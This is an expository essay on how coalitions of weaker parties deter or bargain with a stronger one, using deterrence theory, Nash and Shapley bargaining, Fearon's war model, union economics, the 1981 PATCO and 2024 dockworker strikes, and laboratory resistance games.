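# Deterrence and bargaining by many weaker parties against a stronger one

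## Leverage, deterrence and the handicap of being weaker

Many conflicts set one strong party against several weaker ones, such as an employer against its workers, a government against a crowd, or a great power against its smaller neighbours. The stronger party could beat any of the others singly, and it often has better technology too. Economists, game theorists and scholars of international relations study when the weaker parties can still deter it (keep it from doing something they fear) or win terms that none of them could win alone. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently asked the same question about states that lack the most advanced AI systems, and about humans facing an AI more capable than themselves. The answer depends largely on leverage, the ability to change what another party does or concedes by affecting what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. A party that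 would almost certainly lose a fight can still have leverage if the winner would also lose something by fighting.

In 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, an Athenian fleet of thirty-eight ships came to Melos, an island settled by Spartan colonists that refused to join the Athenian empire. In the Melian dialogue, an ancient account of the talks, the Athenian envoys decline to discuss justice. They say that questions of right arise only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ...". The Melians then appeal to Athens' own interest. They argue that an attack would make enemies of all the remaining neutrals, since each would expect to be next, and that Sparta would send help to its kin. The Athenians reply that the mainland neutrals worry them little, that Sparta will not cross a sea that Athens commands, and that sparing Melos would look like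 weakness to the peoples they already rule. Melos refused to submit. Athens besieged it, killed the men it captured, sold the women and children as slaves and sent five hundred settlers. The Melians had reasoned sensibly about what might restrain Athens, but their argument depended on a coalition, a group of parties that coordinate their actions, and none existed.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes took nearly the opposite view in *Leviathan*. He wrote that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He was writing about human beings, who differ rather little in body and mind, and the claim is less convincing when the gap in strength is wider. Hobbes also qualified it himself. The number of allies needed for safety depends on the enemy, and is large enough when the enemy's advantage is no longer so plain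 as to tempt it to attack. A multitude in which each follows his own judgement gets no protection from its size, because "a very few that agree together" can subdue it. Even a coalition that wins tends to break up once the common enemy has gone. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign with power over all the members, which workers, crowds and small states facing a stronger party usually do not have.

### Punishment, denial and the condition for deterrence

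*Grand Strategy* (McCallion 2025), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, defines two ways to deter. Deterrence by denial prevents an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as a strong defence does. Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening harm that would outweigh the expected gain, for instance through sanctions or retaliatory air strikes, even if the act would succeed. A much weaker party can seldom stop a stronger one, so it usually has to rely on punishment.

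The condition for deterrence is an inequality. In the form that appears in *Deterrence theory*, an attacker holds back if

probability of retaliation × cost of retaliation > probability of success × benefit of success.

Suppose an attacker values a province at 100 and expects to take it with probability 0.9, for an expected gain of 90. The defender can retaliate with damage worth 300. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 0.5, its expected loss is 150 and it does not attack. If it puts the chance at 0.25, the expected loss is 75 and it attacks, although the defender's weapons are the same. Fortifications that cut the chance of success to 0.7 would lower the expected gain to 70, slightly less than the expected loss, and restore deterrence.

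The attacker makes this calculation, so deterrence depends on what it believes. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) on American Cold War policy argued that the ability to retaliate deters only if the enemy understands that it exists and then decides that the risks and losses from acting exceed the gains. In *Double deterrence*, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2023) distinguishes two qualities that the enemy must believe a threat has, capability and credibility. A threat is capable if it would hurt the adversary enough to make it prefer the status quo to a conflict, and credible if the party making it would find it rational to carry out. Weaker parties often have trouble meeting either condition.

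The inequality also compares attacking with holding back, so deterrence requires that the stronger party be safe if it holds back. McCallion takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who called it assurance. A threat to shoot someone who takes one more step works only if that person believes he will be spared if he stops. If a coalition means to ruin the stronger party whatever that party does, the stronger party has no reason to hold back.

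### What each side gets if talks fail

Deterrence asks whether an act will happen at all. Bargaining theory asks on what terms the two sides will settle, and it starts from the disagreement payoff: what a party gets if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should each expect from a negotiation, and he set out conditions for a reasonable answer. The parties pass up no agreement that would be better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally. If some option that they would not have chosen disappears, the outcome stays the same. The scale on which each party measures its own satisfaction makes no difference either. Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all of this. The parties settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains,

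(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is what a party gets from the agreement and d is its disagreement payoff.

His own example is a barter between Bill and Jack. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale, and no other swap gives a product of gains above 60. With money, the rule simplifies to equal profits for both sides over their disagreement payoffs. If two sides are dividing 100 and each gets nothing without a deal, they split it 50–50. If one side has an alternative worth 40, agreement adds only 60, so that side gets 40 plus half of 60, which is 70. If the other side can reduce the value of that alternative to 20, the split becomes 60–40. This is leverage in its simplest form, because the other side gains 10 without improving its own alternative.

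Nash assumed that the two bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. He also confined the paper to cases in which neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, which excludes strikes, blockades and wars. To include them, one has to treat the fight as what happens if bargaining fails and ask what each side would expect from it.

### War as a costly lottery

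The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built his model of war on that step. He wanted to explain why wars happen when both sides would do better to agree beforehand on what the war would settle and keep what it would destroy. In his example, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight. The fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both than fighting.

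Let the prize be worth 1. The stronger side wins a war with probability p, and the war costs it c_S and the weaker side c_W. The stronger side expects p − c_S from fighting, so it accepts any share above that. The weaker side expects 1 − p − c_W, so it accepts any division that leaves the stronger side less than p + c_W. The bargaining range is the set of divisions between these two limits, which both sides prefer to a fight. It exists whenever fighting is costly, given three assumptions that Fearon thinks mild: there is a true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide the prize.

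Costs in the model are relative to the value of the prize. A stronger party with little to gain has a high c_S even if war would do it little damage, so a weaker party's leverage can come from the stronger party's lack of interest.

In a very unequal case, with p = 0.95, c_W = 0.3 and c_S = 0.02, the stronger side expects 0.93 from fighting, so the weaker side can get at most 0.07 from a settlement. Under the Nash solution it gets nothing. The weaker side expects −0.25 from war, and avoiding war saves the two sides 0.32 in total. Splitting that saving equally would give the stronger side 0.93 + 0.16 = 1.09, which is more than the whole prize, so the stronger side gets the whole prize and the weaker side's only gain is avoiding the war.

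Now suppose that twenty weaker parties each add 0.02 to the stronger side's cost, which makes c_S = 0.4, while their own combined losses stay at 0.3. The coalition would still lose nineteen times out of twenty, but the stronger side now expects only 0.55 from war. The weaker side can therefore hold out for as much as 0.45, and its Nash share is 0.10.

| Weaker parties that join | Cost of war to the stronger side | Stronger side's payoff from war | Most the weaker side can get | Weaker side's Nash share |
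|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 48 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.38 |

When the Nash share is above zero, it equals 1 − p + (c_S − c_W)/2. Ten parties together still get nothing, the eleventh brings the first 0.01, and each one after that adds another 0.01. Lowering the stronger side's chance of victory by a point helps the weaker side twice as much as adding a point to the stronger side's losses, so denial works better than punishment where the weaker side can manage it. If the coalition's own losses grew to 0.6 as more parties joined the fight, the Nash share of twenty parties would fall back to zero, although the most they could get would still be 0.45.

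The last row of the table connects bargaining with deterrence. Twenty parties that refused to give up any of the prize would not deter an attack, because the stronger side would rather fight for an expected 0.55 than have nothing. They could deter an attack if they kept 0.45 and conceded the rest. Protecting the whole prize by punishment alone would take forty-eight parties.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different axioms than Nash's and derives a different unique solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Applied to the same numbers, this rule gives a single weaker party about 0.01 and the coalition of twenty about 0.18. These amounts differ from those under Nash's rule, but the coalition still gets more than a single weaker party.

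The outcome also depends on who makes the offer. In Fearon's simplest version, one state makes a demand, and the other can only accept it or fight. With full information, the first state demands the most that the other will accept rather than fight. If the stronger side makes the demand, the weaker side gets nothing in either example, because getting nothing is still better for it than fighting, which is worth −0.25. Raising the stronger side's costs makes concessions possible, but to get them the weaker side must also be able to refuse a bad offer and convince the stronger side that it would.

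### Why rational parties still fight

If a bargaining range always exists, something must stop parties that fight from finding it or keeping to it. Fearon finds two convincing explanations. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to lie about it because it gains by seeming tougher than it is. The other side therefore learns nothing from a plain announcement of strength or resolve, since a weak party would make the same one.

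His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan and conceded little in a year of negotiations. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region, but it could not use this to win concessions. Russia would have had no reason to believe claims about the quality of the Japanese army without proof, and proof would have revealed the plan of attack. Weaker parties often face this dilemma, since surprise may be one of their few advantages.

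The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. Fearon applies this to a power that is growing. Suppose a prize yields 1 a year and both sides value each year's yield at 0.9 of the previous year's, so that the whole stream is worth 10. A weaker side with even odds today expects 5 from fighting now, less the cost of the war. Its opponent's chance of victory will rise to 0.95 next year and stay there. If the weaker side keeps the peace, it can receive at most all of this year's yield and 0.05 a year after that, which is worth 1.45 in total. It therefore does better to fight now if the war costs it less than 3.55. Neither side has misjudged anything, and the weaker side need not expect an attack. It fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later. The growing power would gladly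 promise restraint, but it cannot make the promise binding. It can sometimes give away part of its new strength instead, which is how Fearon interprets the territorial "compensation" of classical European diplomacy.

Fearon allowed a third possibility, a prize that no one can divide, such as a throne, but he thought it weak because the parties can usually add money or other issues to the deal. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. *War Is in the Error Term* accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient, because whether war breaks out in a particular case remains something like the toss of a coin. A coalition can therefore use the theory to see where it has leverage, but it cannot be sure that a given confrontation will end in a settlement.

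### The advantage of being unable to retreat

Schelling's best-known contribution concerns how hard it is for the weaker side to refuse. *Coercing Fluently* (Pfaff 2022), a US Army War College monograph, summarizes his argument that a bargainer concedes once it believes the opponent will not. A party that has visibly lost the ability to back down therefore has an advantage, because only the other side can then prevent a breakdown.

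For example, suppose the coalition of twenty demands 0.40 and threatens to fight for it. If it remains free to choose, it will drop the demand at the last moment, because fighting is worth −0.25 to it and submitting is worth 0. The stronger side knows this and waits. But if the members have bound themselves to fight if refused, even if they no longer want to, the stronger side must choose between 0.60 in peace and 0.55 in war, and it takes the 0.60. Commitment can move a settlement only within the bargaining range, so the same approach wouldn't help a single weaker party, because the stronger side expects 0.93 from fighting that party and would choose to fight.

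American troops in West Germany and Japan during the Cold War were a commitment of this kind. McCallion describes them as a tripwire. In Schelling's phrasing, they were there less to fight than to die. An attack would have killed them and pulled the United States into the war through events it did not control. Their presence made it easier to believe a threat that an American president might not have wanted to carry out.

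Zagare objects to the reasoning behind much of this. Schelling wrote that being fully rational or in control of one's country, or seeming to be, does not always help. Zagare argues that classical deterrence theory therefore treats the same leaders as rational when someone deters them and irrational when they deter others, and that such a theory can support almost any conclusion. He instead counts a threat as credible only if carrying it out would be rational when the time comes. His objection is stronger against bluster and feigned madness than against a tripwire, which changes the situation in which leaders will later have to choose.

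A party may also have sound reasons to fight a battle it expects to lose. Fearon gives Finland and the Chechens as examples of small groups that resisted a much larger power to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Pfaff makes the related point that a weak target often refuses even a small demand from a strong opponent because it expects more demands to follow. Stronger parties reason the same way, as the Athenians did when they worried about what their subjects would think.

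Threats are easy to make, so the other side has to see the threatener give up or risk something, for example by moving troops or by putting its leader in a position where retreating would lose support at home. Fearon points out that such signals show resolve but also raise the risk of war. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, they will end up in a fight that neither wanted.

The means of punishment must also survive long enough to be used. This was central to President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute article quotes. He said enough retaliatory forces had to survive a first strike, and then get through the enemy's defences, to inflict unacceptable loss. If a surprise attack could disable fifteen of the twenty parties before they acted, the cost of war to the stronger side would fall from 0.40 to 0.10, and its payoff from war would rise to 0.85.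 Any settlement that left it with less than that would give it a reason to attack.

### From numbers to leverage

The arithmetic so far assumes that the twenty parties act as one, but each decides for itself and often decides not to join. Suppose that the coalition's 0.10 is divided equally among all twenty parties, whether or not they took part, as happens when the prize is a general wage rise or a withdrawn tariff. Each gets 0.005. If one party stays out, the total drops to 0.09 and each gets 0.0045. That party loses only 0.0005 by staying out, so it will stay out if the burden of taking part is greater than that. This is free riding, leaving others to bear the burden of achieving a result that benefits all. If ten parties stay out for the same reason, the total falls to zero.

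A coalition can fail even when no member wants to shirk. In a coordination problem, each party would act if enough others did, but none is sure that they will. In the example, the first party to join takes a risk and gains nothing unless at least ten more join. Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble coordinating, since they can talk to each other. Coordination is harder among twenty parties, some of whom may have no safe way to talk.

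The stronger party can divide and conquer by favouring some weaker parties so that they do not help the others. Conceding 0.006 each to ten of the twenty in return for standing aside would total 0.06, and would save it the 0.10 that it would otherwise concede to all of them. It can also look for replacements. Withholding something hurts the stronger party only until it can get that thing elsewhere, so leverage lasts longest for a group that is indispensable, meaning that the stronger party would lose much of what it wants without the group and could not soon replace it. The stronger party can also disarm its opponents, by force or as part of a settlement.

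Disarmament by agreement brings back the commitment problem. If the twenty accept their 0.10, disband, and give up their means of hurting the stronger side, the cost of fighting any one of them falls back to 0.02, and the Nash share at the next negotiation is zero. The stronger party may have made its offer in good faith and still find, a year later, that it has no reason to honour it, so the terms are safe only while the coalition could form again.

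## Workers facing one employer: when uniting raises the weaker side's share

Forming a coalition takes effort, so its members first need to know whether it would win them more than they could get separately. Economists usually study this question using workers who face a single employer. The employer is stronger because it owns the plant and can usually last longer without any one worker than that worker can last without wages. In some standard models of bargaining, workers who unite get a smaller share than workers who negotiate one by one.

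To compare the two arrangements, one needs a rule for dividing a sum among more than two parties. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time in random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to what the group can produce. A party's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For party i among n parties it is

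φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of other parties, v(S) is what that group can produce by itself, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With only two parties dividing money, the rule gives the same result as the Nash bargaining solution.

### Replaceable and indispensable workers

Suppose an employer and two workers can produce an output worth 1. The employer can produce nothing without a worker, either worker can do the whole job, and neither has another job to go to. Each party's share is the average of what it adds over the six orders in which the three can arrive. The employer adds 1 whenever a worker is already there, which happens in four orders, so it gets 2/3. Each worker adds 1 only by arriving after the employer and before the other worker, which happens in one order, so each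 gets 1/6 and together they get 1/3. If they form a union, there are only two parties and neither can produce without the other, so the union gets 1/2. The workers gain because the employer can no longer turn to one of them when the other asks for more.

Now suppose the job requires both workers. Only the last party to arrive adds anything, and each of the three is last in two of the six orders. Each gets 1/3, so separate workers get 2/3 between them, while a union still gets 1/2. Uniting lowers the workers' share because it replaces two parties who could each stop production with one.

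The same reasoning applies to n workers, with the employer equally likely to arrive in each of the n + 1 positions. If the job needs only one worker, the employer adds 1 unless it arrives first, so the workers together get 1/(n + 1). If the job needs all n workers, the employer adds 1 only if it arrives last, so the workers together get n/(n + 1).

| Number of workers | Joint share of separate workers when any one is enough | Joint share of separate workers when the job takes all | Share of a union |
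|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

No real employer pays out 99 per cent of its revenue because a hundred people each hold a veto, since one that expected to would not open the plant. But workers do consider how separate vetoes affect their share when they choose how to organise, according to *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988). In its model, two groups of workers decide whether to organise jointly or separately before they bargain with a firm. They form one union if they are substitutes in production, meaning that one group can do the other's work, and two unions if they are complements, meaning that each group is worth more when the other is also at work.

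*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives the general condition for two parties to gain by merging under the Shapley value. Their complementarity is the amount by which their joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate ones. Merging raises their combined share if the presence of other parties reduces this complementarity, and lowers their share if the presence of others increases it. In the example, the workers produce nothing without the employer, so their complementarity is 0. With the employer present, it falls to 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 when either worker is enough, and rises to 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 when the job takes both.

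Most workforces lie between these extremes. Stole and Zwiebel (1993), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, modelled a firm in which any employee can reopen wage talks at any time before production. In their model, the firm's profit equals the average of the profits it would make with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n workers if it paid them only the going outside wage. They compare three technologies, each of which produces 100 with 100 units of labour that could earn nothing elsewhere. If output grows with the square of the workforce, so that the last workers add the most, the firm keeps about a third. It keeps half if output grows in proportion to the workforce, and two thirds if output grows with the square root, so that the last workers add little. A union bargains over the whole workforce at once, which brings the firm's share to a half in every case. Unionising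 therefore helps workers when each additional worker adds less than the one before, and hurts them when each adds more. Diminishing returns are common in established workplaces, so the model is more favourable to unions than the paradox alone suggests.

An employer can also make its workers more replaceable by hiring more of them. In another of Stole and Zwiebel's examples, one worker produces 6, two produce 7, and each could earn 2 elsewhere. With one worker, the firm and the worker split the gain of 4, so the wage is 4 and the profit is 2. Hiring a second worker adds only 1 to output, but it lowers the wage to 2.33 each and raises the profit to 2.33. The firm pays the second worker more than that worker adds to output in order to weaken the first worker's bargaining position. If the two then formed a union, they would get 2.75 each and leave the firm 1.50, so a firm that expected a union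 would hire only one.

These shares depend on how the negotiations are structured. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found an error in the step-by-step negotiation that Stole and Zwiebel had used to justify their result. When the firm settles with workers in a fixed queue, those at the front do better than those at the back, because the firm recovers part of an early raise by paying later workers less. Brügemann and colleagues recover the Shapley value by sending any worker who rejects the firm's counteroffer to the end of the queue. The formula holds under that rule, but it leaves out the influence an employer has when it can choose the order of its negotiations.

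### The joint-bargaining paradox

When the job needs every worker, those who unite get a smaller share. This is an example of a paradox that the game theorist John Harsanyi described in 1977, in which a person can do worse bargaining as a member of a coalition than alone. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, extended Nash's rule to groups and found that the paradox remains wherever nobody gets anything unless everyone agrees. They also showed that a coalition can benefit its members in other situations, such as when some parties can make a deal without the rest. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, stated the rule exactly. It maximises the product of everyone's gains after raising each person's gain to the power 1/c, where c is the size of that person's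 group. Each member counts for less in a larger group, so a union of two has the same total weight as the employer and gets 1/2.

Chae and Heidhues explain the loss by saying that people who join a group trade several "rights to talk" for one. This suggests letting each group propose in proportion to its size. Vidal-Puga (2005) tried this in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, using a model where parties take turns making proposals. In one three-party example, two partners get about 1.135 each if they bargain separately. If they bargain as a unit, they get 1.125 each with one chance to propose and 1.167 each with two. In a later paper of the same title, Vidal-Puga (2012) found that this rule removes the paradox in every convex game, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The case of two indispensable workers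 is a convex game.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derived from axioms a family of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a power α of zero or more. Two indispensable workers who form a union against one employer would together get 1/2 if α is 0 and 2/3 if α is 1. They would also get 2/3 in total if they bargained separately.

It is unclear why an employer should concede more to a negotiator just because the negotiator represents more people. Vidal-Puga accepts that under his rule even a member who contributes nothing can strengthen a coalition. If so, either side could pad its delegation. Chae and Heidhues's rule, which treats a group as a single bargainer, seems more realistic for a union that can only call a strike or not call one. Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* supports this with a model in which two groups divide a fixed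 sum. A group's share does not depend on its size but rises with the majority it requires to ratify a deal, presumably because a stricter requirement makes a poor offer harder to accept. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) adds a reason why groups may bargain harder than individuals. When members disagree about strategy and are unsure of the other side's resolve, they all favour more aggressive offers than they would make alone, because they can learn from the response how far the other side will go. These offers also increase the risk that talks fail.

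Economists found a similar problem in markets where people can change partners. The standard tool is the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving to deal among themselves. Robert Aumann had shown that traders who form a syndicate, agreeing to act as one, could lose by it in the core, and *Disadvantageous Syndicates* (Postlewaite and Rosenthal, 1974) gave an example meant to make this plain. An example with two workers and two employers shows how it happens. The first employer can produce 1 with either worker, the second can produce 1 only with both, and all four together can produce 1.5. Each worker can threaten to leave with the first employer, and the only division in the core gives 0.5 to each worker, 0.5 to the first employer and nothing to the second. If the workers bind themselves to move only together, they lose those separate threats, and the core then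 also contains a division that gives the workers 0.5 in total and each employer 0.5. The workers might also do better than before, since the core now allows them anything up to 1.5, but they are no longer assured of getting 1.

A coalition can help its members even when they do not compete with each other. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues consider two independent markets, each with one buyer and one seller, and find that joining two players on the same side can increase their bargaining power. Their main example is cable operators negotiating with broadcasters, but the same could hold for workers at two firms. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that economists have no widely applicable account of how a group divides a gain when smaller coalitions within it can leave. Most unions that contain several trades are groups of this kind.

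### Machines that can do the work

So far the employer has had nothing to fall back on. Suppose that it can produce a by itself, with machines or with managers doing the work, and that output with workers is still 1. Only 1 − a is left to bargain over. In every case above, the workers' share shrinks in that proportion. Separate workers get (1 − a)/(n + 1) if any one of them is enough, and n(1 − a)/(n + 1) if anything beyond a takes all of them. A union gets (1 − a)/2. For two workers:

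| What the employer can produce without workers | Joint share of separate workers when one is enough | Joint share of separate workers when the job takes both | Share of a union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Uniting still raises what replaceable workers get by half for any value of a below 1, but that amount shrinks as a rises, and so does the gain from uniting. In the table, automation has this effect even if the employer never installs the machines, because being able to use them if talks fail is enough to raise its disagreement payoff.

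Technology that makes workers more productive can raise or lower a union's share. If a new machine raises total output to 1.2 but is useless without operators, the union's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the machine also lets the employer produce 0.6 alone, the union's share falls to 0.3, even though total output is still higher than before. The workers gain only if the technology raises output with them by more than it raises output without them.

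Automation can also divide a workforce. In the earlier example, two workers must both be present, and each gets 1/3. If a machine takes over one worker's job, that worker's share falls to nothing. Only the other worker and the employer are still needed, so the remaining worker's share rises to 1/2. That worker has reason to welcome the machine, even though the workers' joint share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the next machine may take the remaining job. A union formed beforehand, with an agreed rule for sharing its 1/2, would remove that reason.

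Stole and Zwiebel show that having to negotiate wages, rather than taking them as given, leads a firm to invest less in equipment that raises what an additional worker adds, since workers would capture part of the return. The firm also invests more in equipment that lowers this contribution. Some automation may therefore pay for itself through lower wages even when it would not do so through higher output.

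### The air-traffic controllers, 1981

On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 of the roughly 17,000 US air-traffic controllers went on strike. Their union, PATCO, had asked for a raise of $10,000 a year for each controller, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement, which the government estimated would cost about $770 million. Its leaders had accepted an offer worth around $40 million in June, but the members rejected it by a vote of about 95 per cent. The vote fits the prediction that groups bargain aggressively, and the strike that followed was the kind of breakdown that such bargaining risks.

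The controllers had good reason to think they were indispensable. A flight passes from one control centre to another, so a gap anywhere disrupts traffic elsewhere, and a new controller needs years of training. But the Federal Aviation Administration, which employed them, had prepared a plan to run a smaller system. The agency staffed the towers with supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work and several hundred military controllers, and ordered airlines to cut flights at the busiest airports. Traffic was about half its normal level at first and roughly three quarters within weeks. The pilots could have stopped the system by refusing to fly, but they kept working.

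If flights are a rough measure of output, a was about 0.5 at the start and 0.75 soon afterwards. A union's share would have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.13. This doesn't explain why the controllers got nothing, since full service was still worth more than partial service, which left something to divide. But the government also had a reputation to protect, because federal law forbade the strike and a concession would have encouraged other federal employees to try the same. President Reagan had also publicly given the strikers 48 hours to return, which made it harder for him to back down. About 1,300 returned. He dismissed more than 11,000 others and barred them from federal employment, and in October the federal labour authority withdrew PATCO's right to represent controllers.

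The strikers had few other employers to turn to, because the government employed nearly all civilian controllers in the country. The agency needed most of a decade to restore its staffing. The controllers were right that it could not soon replace them in full, but it only had to keep enough aircraft flying while it trained their successors.

### The dockworkers, 2024–25

The International Longshoremen's Association closed 36 ports from Maine to Texas on 1 October 2024, when about 45,000 dockworkers walked out. It was the union's first strike along the whole coast since 1977. These ports handle around half of US container trade, and JPMorgan analysts estimated the cost to the American economy at up to $5 billion a day.

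Both sides of Horn and Wolinsky's result apply on the docks. A terminal needs both crane operators and workers who secure containers, so the trades within a port are complements. The ports are partly substitutes, because a ship bound for New York can often unload in Savannah instead. If each port had its own union, shipping companies could divert cargo from any port where the union demanded more. A union covering the whole coast removes most of that choice, although some ships could still go to Canada or the Pacific coast. The employers had also united, in the United States Maritime Alliance, so the talks were close to the two-party case.

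In 2024 the dockworkers wanted a 77 per cent raise over six years, and the employers had offered nearly 50 per cent. After a three-day strike they agreed on about 62 per cent, which takes the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour. That is close to the midpoint, though negotiators choose their opening positions with a midpoint in mind. The strike was legal and, unlike in 1981, the government was not the employer. President Biden could have tried to raise the employers' disagreement payoff by seeking a court order to suspend the strike for 80 days, but he declined.

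The wage deal left automation unresolved, and the two sides extended the old contract to 15 January 2025 while they kept negotiating. They were now bargaining over the value of *a*. A union that gets half of the gain when *a* is 0 would get only 0.2 at the next negotiation if *a* had risen to 0.6 by then, so it has reason to give up some pay now to keep *a* from rising. The employers had an equally good reason to want the machines, and they argued that American ports were falling behind automated ones abroad.

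The union and the employers reached agreement on 8 January, a week before the deadline, and union members ratified it in February with nearly 99 per cent in favour. The contract keeps the ban on fully automated equipment but lets employers introduce other new technology under rules that protect union jobs. Union leaders had wanted to exclude partial automation as well.

A ban on useful machines shrinks the total that the two sides share, so in principle both could do better if the employers automated freely and paid the dockworkers for it. Dockworkers on the Pacific coast made a bargain of this kind in 1960, accepting labour-saving methods in return for an employer-financed fund for pensions and guaranteed pay. Such a bargain faces a commitment problem, because once the machines are running, the employers need fewer dockworkers and have less reason to renew generous terms. A ban keeps the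 workers necessary only while it is in force, and the present contract expires on 30 September 2030.

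## Laboratory tests of resistance to a stronger leader

Many weaker parties lack the votes, contracts and strike funds that a union can use to hold its members to a joint demand, and each decides for itself whether to act against the stronger party. Game theorists have worked out when such parties would still act together, and experimental economists have paid people to play some of these games.

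### The n-person duel

In an n-person duel, players shoot in a fixed order and the last survivor wins. Each player has a hit rate, the probability of killing whomever it aims at. The players make no agreements, so they can combine against someone only by separately choosing the same target. In *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*, Mastrakoulis and Kehagias (2024) study a version in which every player must shoot at someone on its turn. They prove that the game always has an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, each player aims at the opponent whose death would give the shooter the best chance of winning.

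In one example, four players have hit rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70. The three weak players all aim at the strongest because each would have a better chance against a weaker opponent in the two-player duel that ends the game. A player with hit rate p who shoots first against an opponent with hit rate q wins that duel with probability p/(p + q − pq). Shooting first, the weakest player would win with probability 0.07 against the strongest and 0.34 against the player with a hit rate of 0.10. Killing another weak player would also remove someone who is shooting at the strongest.

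Even so, the strongest player wins with probability 0.49 when the weakest shoots first, and 0.67 when it shoots first itself. It aims at the most accurate of its three opponents, so the strongest member of an informal coalition is in the most danger. When the weakest shoots first, that member wins with probability only 0.13, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the two less accurate players.

With three players, everyone aims at the strongest opponent, whatever the hit rates. With four or more, players often choose a different target. Suppose that A and B never miss, C has a hit rate of 0.70 and D has a hit rate of 0.50, and that C shoots first. If C kills A or B, the other one shoots next and kills C, who is now the more dangerous of its two opponents. If C kills D, then A and B shoot at each other, and C gets a shot at the winner. C therefore aims at D, and wins with probability 0.66. In a five-player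 example with hit rates from 0.25 down to 0.04, each player except the weakest aims at the next weaker one, and the weakest aims at the strongest.

Mastrakoulis and Kehagias call the games in which all the weaker players attack the strongest a "small, not representative, subset" of the possible cases. Their rules also favour joint attacks, because no player may hold fire. In a classic three-player puzzle that allows players to hold fire, the weakest does best by missing on purpose while the other two fight.

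### The collective resistance game

Nobody in a duel can submit or take a bribe. The political scientist Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), analysed a game that includes both. A leader can take wealth from one or both of two responders, A and B, or leave them alone. The responders then decide at the same time whether to acquiesce or challenge. Challenging costs 1 whether or not it works, and the leader fails only if both challenge. The economists Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, used these payoffs, listed in the order leader, A, B:

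| Leader's choice | Both acquiesce | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes from neither | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A, shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from B, shares with A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

A victim loses 6 units, but the leader gains only 3, because taking the wealth destroys half of it. A leader who takes from one responder gives 1 of those 3 units to the other, the beneficiary.

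If the leader takes from both, the responders have a coordination problem. Each gets 7 if they challenge together, 2 if they both submit and 1 for challenging alone, so joint resistance and joint submission are both stable. The leader can avoid joint resistance by taking from only one responder, say A. B then gets 9 by acquiescing and 7 by joining a successful challenge, so a self-interested B acquiesces whatever A does. A expects this and submits too. The game played once has three equilibria in which nobody randomises: the leader takes from both and neither resists, it takes from A alone, or it takes from B alone. The leader takes from at least one responder in all three, although leaving both alone would give the three players the largest total, 22.

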